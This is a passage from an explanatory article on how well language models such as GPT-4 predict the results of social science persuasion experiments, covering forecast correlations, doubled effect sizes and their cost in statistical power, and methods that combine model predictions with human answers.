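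Ashokkumar's team calculated the effects from simulated respondents instead of asking GPT-4 for them directly. They described a hypothetical American, gave GPT-4 the material that real participants in one condition had seen, and had it estimate that person's answer to the survey question. They then averaged the simulated answers in each condition and subtracted one average from the other. Simulated answers often vary too little, but that matters less here because the calculation uses only averages.

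Subtraction also removes any error that is the same in both conditions. Here is an invented example, with answers on a scale from 0 to 100:

| | Average without the message | Average with the message | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 50 | 52 | 2 |
| Model A | 60 | 64 | 4 |
| Model B | 51 | 50 | −1 |

Model A overestimates both averages by at least 10 points, but correctly predicts that the message raises support. Model B's estimates are within 2 points of both averages, but it gets the direction of the effect wrong.

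Flattery is a less likely explanation here than it was for GPT-4's item means, because everyone answers the same question and any tendency to give the flattering answer largely cancels out. But a forecaster could still get many effects roughly right just by noticing what each message argues and how forcefully, since messages usually move opinion in the direction they argue for, if they move it at all.

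### How well the predictions matched

In 2024, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues circulated an early version of the study as *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*. That version covered 476 effects, and the correlation between predicted and real effects was 0.85. The correlation was also strong in the published version, which covers 469 effects.

GPT-4's training data could have included some of these experiments. The researchers therefore looked separately at studies that had not been published or posted online before the training data ended, so GPT-4 couldn't have memorized their results. The correlation for these studies was 0.90 in the 2024 version of the paper and remained high in the published version. GPT-4 isn't necessarily better at predicting new studies than old ones, since the two sets of effects may differ in how much they vary.

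This check is harder to repeat with newer models. In *Social Science Moves In Silico* (Miller, 2025), an article for Stanford University, Hewitt explains that newer models' training data include more recent studies and that some of the models can search the web. Hewitt suggests an archive of studies that have never been online. Recording the predictions before anyone answers, as Monsa's team did, is simpler.

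The correlation of 0.85 covers effects from all 70 experiments, which differ in subject and method. Part of GPT-4's success may come from recognising which subjects people are easily persuaded about. Researchers usually have to choose between several messages about the same subject, which is harder. Megastudies are closer to this choice because they test many interventions at once against the same outcome. GPT-4's correlations were lower in 15 megastudies with 606 effects, and the pooled forecasts of experts were about as accurate as GPT-4's. This suggests that the effects are hard for anyone to tell apart, perhaps because they are all similar in size.

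GPT-4 was about as accurate as pooled human forecasts in the main archive, too. Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models help predict results*, had already found a similar result for one large experiment about emotions, gender and social perceptions. The correlation with the real effects was 0.89 for GPT-4's forecasts, 0.87 for the combined forecasts of 119 experts, and 0.07 for the forecasts of GPT-3.5, GPT-4's predecessor. In a second study, people from a university's participant pool made more accurate forecasts when they could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4.

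Writing about the Nature study in The Conversation, the economist Steve Bickley points out that combining GPT-4's predictions with human forecasts was more accurate than using either alone. This works if the two make different mistakes. Suppose that each correlates with the real effects at 0.7, and that they are put on the same scale and averaged. The average correlates with the real effects at 0.81 if the two correlate with each other at 0.5, but at only 0.72 if they correlate with each other at 0.9.

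GPT-4 may do less well on interactions, which are effects that depend on who is being persuaded or on a second condition. For instance, a message might persuade young people but not old ones. *The AI interviewer*, a paper on interviews conducted by language models, cites a replication of 154 psychology experiments in which GPT-4 reproduced 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions. Ashokkumar's team found that GPT-4 performed broadly well across demographic groups, though Bickley notes that some differences in accuracy favoured white and Republican samples.

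### Effects twice as large as the real ones

GPT-4 systematically overestimated the effects, by a factor of around two according to Bickley. The correlation doesn't reflect this, because doubling every prediction leaves r unchanged. GPT-4's predictions were therefore useful for ranking effects but not for estimating their size.

Size matters most when a researcher decides how many people to recruit. Researchers usually express an effect as d, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation of the answers. For an 80% chance of detecting an effect with the usual significance test, each group needs about

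n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

people. The effect is squared, so halving it quadruples the sample:

| Effect (d) | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 0.20 | 393 |
| 0.10 | 1,570 |
| 0.05 | 6,280 |

Suppose GPT-4 predicts an effect of 0.20 and the real one is 0.10. A researcher who trusts the prediction recruits 393 people per group and has only a 29% chance of detecting the effect. Most such researchers would wrongly conclude that a useful message may not work. At this sample size, a result is significant only if the estimated effect is at least 0.14, so every significant result in the right direction would overstate the real effect by at least 40% and seem to confirm GPT-4's forecast.

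If researchers also take the standard deviation from the simulated answers, and those answers vary too little, d becomes even larger. In Wang and colleagues' study, the people GPT-4o simulated from short descriptions had only 64% of the human spread in trait scores. With that spread and a doubled difference between the averages, d would be about three times too large, and the experiment would need nearly ten times as many people as planned.

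Halving every prediction works only if the model always overestimates effects about twofold. *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* (Kolluri, Wu and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which language models overestimated effects by 2 to 10 times. If the real effect is 0.05 and the model predicts 0.20, halving gives 0.10. A researcher who plans for an effect of 0.10 recruits 1,570 people per group and again has only a 29% chance of detecting the real effect.

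### Realistic answers, wrong effects

Researchers can't check a model's prediction of an effect that no experiment has measured yet, so they may instead check whether the simulated answers look like real ones. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (Li and Ji, 2026) tested whether this is a good substitute. It used an experiment in which 59,508 people in 62 countries had seen one of 11 messages or exercises about climate change, or none. Three small language models predicted each person's belief in climate change, support for climate policies and environmental action. Li and Ji compared the models' errors, in points on a scale from 0 to 100, with those of two simple regression models fitted to human data.

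| | Language models | Regressions |
|---|---|---|
| Average error for a person's answers | 24.3 to 26.1 | 23.0 to 23.7 |
| Average error for a treatment effect | 8.7 to 9.4 | 4.3 to 4.4 |

The language models were almost as good as the regressions at predicting answers, but their errors on the effects were about twice as large. Across countries, the two kinds of error were nearly unrelated, with a correlation of 0.10, so the realism of a country's simulated answers was a poor guide to the accuracy of its predicted effects.

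Li and Ji also tried choosing the instructions that gave the most realistic answers, as a researcher without experimental results might do. The best method by that standard was to show the models examples from similar respondents, but this increased the error in the predicted effects in 8 of 9 combinations of model and outcome. For Claude 3 Haiku's predictions about action, the error rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points. Having the models reason from a psychological theory about values, beliefs and norms reduced the error in 8 of the 9 combinations, but a researcher judging only by realism would not reliably have chosen that method.

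The three models were GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku. All are far weaker than the best models of late 2026, so newer ones may make smaller errors. Predicting people's answers would still be different from predicting how an experiment changes them, and this applies to personality questionnaires too. Even if GPT-4 had predicted every item mean in Monsa's study perfectly, a clinician couldn't assume that it would also predict how a course of therapy changes those means.

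### "Illusions of understanding"

Bickley's main objection comes from the American scholars Lisa Messeri and Molly Crockett, who have warned that AI systems can create "illusions of understanding". On this view, a good forecast makes people more likely to think that they, or the model, know why an intervention works. But the forecast may only reflect patterns in text, and a researcher who mistakes it for an explanation has less reason to look for the real one.

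GPT-4's accurate predictions for unpublished studies show that it can extend patterns to new experiments, but they don't resolve this objection. Those experiments were of the same general kind as earlier ones, with American participants answering survey questions, and knowing why a message works matters more when the circumstances change.

Li and Ji tested this more directly by rewriting three of the climate interventions to remove or reverse their persuasive force. If the model's predictions reflected how the interventions worked, they should have changed accordingly. The predictions for beliefs and policy support generally did. When the researchers reversed the message about scientific consensus, for example, the predicted effect on belief fell by 4.5 points. The predictions for action changed in no clear direction. Removing the persuasive force from the same message raised the predicted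 effect on action by 3.5 points.

The models seem to have inferred people's actions partly from their attitudes. Among the real participants, belief in climate change correlated with action at only 0.11. In GPT-4o-mini's answers, the correlation was 0.39 with the basic instructions and 0.75 when the model reasoned from the theory of values and norms. The human data hardly support the plausible story in its predictions, that people who believe in climate change also act on it. This is a good example of what worries Messeri and Crockett. However, inferring actions from attitudes can't explain all of the errors, since the instructions that produced the 0.75 correlation also gave the most accurate predictions of effects overall.

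### Pilot testing

The objection is weaker if researchers use the predictions only to decide what to test. Ashokkumar's team assessed several such uses, including pilot testing, choosing between interventions and identifying published effects that need replication. They also surveyed 460 social scientists about likely uses and risks. Hewitt told Miller that anyone designing a study to change attitudes to climate or vaccines could simulate it first and use the results "to augment" their intuition, but that human participants remain essential.

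Suppose a team has written 20 messages, can afford to test five, and uses forecasts to choose which five. A poor forecast might lead the team to discard the best message, but it can't make a useless message appear to work, because the chosen messages are still tested on real people. Even moderately accurate forecasts would save the team money. If the forecasts had a correlation of 0.4 with the real effects, the team would pick the better of two messages 63% of the time.

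A small pilot with real people also gives a poor estimate of an effect's size. With 50 people per group, the estimate of d has a standard error of about 0.20, twice the size of a true effect of 0.10. Instead of relying on either kind of pilot, researchers can choose a sample large enough to detect the smallest effect that would matter in practice. A human pilot can still reveal problems that a simulation may miss, such as participants who misunderstand a question or don't read the message.

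People who want to spread harmful messages can also use a model to rank them by persuasiveness, so safeguards that only stop the model from writing such messages may not be enough.

### Combining predictions with human answers

In *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, Van Loon and Kanopka (2026) propose a way to use predictions in the experiment itself without letting the model's errors bias the result. Researchers collect real answers from some participants and model predictions for all of them. They then use the real answers to measure how far off the predictions are and correct for the difference.

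For example, suppose 1,000 people see a message, and the researchers survey a random 200 of them. The 200 give an average answer of 3.4, but the model predicted an average of 3.9 for them, so it was 0.5 too high. Its average prediction for all 1,000 is 3.8. Subtracting 0.5 gives a corrected estimate of 3.3. The researchers do the same calculation for the control group, then subtract that estimate from the first to estimate the treatment effect.

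The correction works even if the model is badly wrong, because the 200 people are a random sample of the group. If the model's predictions were all a point higher, the error measured on the 200 would also be a point larger, and the estimate would still be 3.3. The correction can also make the estimate more precise. If the 200 happen to be unusually enthusiastic and the model predicts this from their descriptions, the correction compensates for it.

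However, poor predictions can make the estimate less precise. Arbour, Ben-Michael and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Variance Reduction in Randomized Experiments*, show when this happens. If the predictions vary as much as the real answers, they must correlate with them at more than 0.5 over people. At 0.2, the simple correction would increase the variance of a group's estimated average by 60%. Arbour and colleagues therefore recommend ordinary regression, which estimates from the data how much weight the predictions deserve. In the example, the estimate becomes

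3.4 + b × (3.8 − 3.9)

where b is the slope of the line that best predicts the real answers from the model's. If the predictions are useless, b is close to zero and the estimate stays at about 3.4, the average of the real answers.

With this method, the predictions reduce the variance by at most r², where r is again a correlation over people within one condition. The correlation of 0.85 over treatment effects is irrelevant here. The correlations over people in studies of individual prediction are a better guide, and they were much lower:

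| Correlation over people | Largest reduction in variance | 1,000 participants are worth at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4% | 1,042 |
| 0.4 | 16% | 1,190 |
| 0.7 | 49% | 1,961 |

At 0.2, the level digital twins reached on new questions, a researcher would gain the equivalent of 42 extra participants. Arbour and colleagues tried their method on a large set of survey experiments, a marketing test and an experiment on a technology platform, and describe the gains as "real if modest". The benefits were greater where researchers had a lot of text or other unstructured information about people. When the data were already in a table, conventional statistical programs could do as well as a language model or better.

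A cheaper design would show everyone the message and use the model's predictions in place of a control group. Arbour and colleagues show that this gives a biased estimate of the message's effect unless the predictions are right on average. Suppose the real averages are 3.4 with the message and 3.3 without it. If the model predicts an average of 3.8 without the message, the message will appear to lower the average by 0.4, when it actually raises it by 0.1.

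### Training models on past experiments

GPT-4 made its predictions in the Nature study without special training on experiments. Kolluri and colleagues tried to improve on this approach with SocSci210, a data set of 2.9 million answers from 400,491 participants in 210 American social science experiments. They further trained two openly available models on these data to predict a person's answer from their demographic details, the experimental condition and the question.

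The researchers mainly measured how closely the distribution of predicted answers matched the real one in each condition. Their measure, the Wasserstein distance, is the average distance the predicted answers would have to move to produce the real distribution, as a share of the scale's length. If half of the real people answer 2 and half answer 4 on a scale from 1 to 5, and the model always predicts 3, every prediction must move one point. The scale spans four points, so the distance is 0.25.

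The better model's predictions for experiments that were not in its training data were 26% closer to the human distributions than before the training, and 13% closer than GPT-4o's. Kolluri and colleagues give higher figures, 36% and 15%, in the abstract printed in the conference proceedings.

Li and Ji's results show that matching the answers better doesn't guarantee more accurate effects. Suppose a model's distance is 0.05 in both conditions of an experiment with a scale from 1 to 7. If all its predictions are too high by that amount, the predicted effect is exactly right. If they are too high in one condition and too low in the other, the predicted effect is off by 0.10 of the scale, or 0.6 points. With a standard deviation of 1.5, d is off by 0.4, which is four times the real effect in the example about sample sizes.

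Training a model on some conditions of an experiment improved the match between its predictions and the results for the other conditions by 71%. Part of this gain may come from learning how people usually answer that experiment's questions, regardless of which message they saw. Learning this would help little with predicting the messages' effects, but it could be useful for questionnaires. Training on only 10% of an experiment's data reduced the prediction error for the remaining participants by 13%. A psychologist with a new questionnaire could similarly survey a small group, train a model on their answers, and check its predictions against a second group before relying on them.
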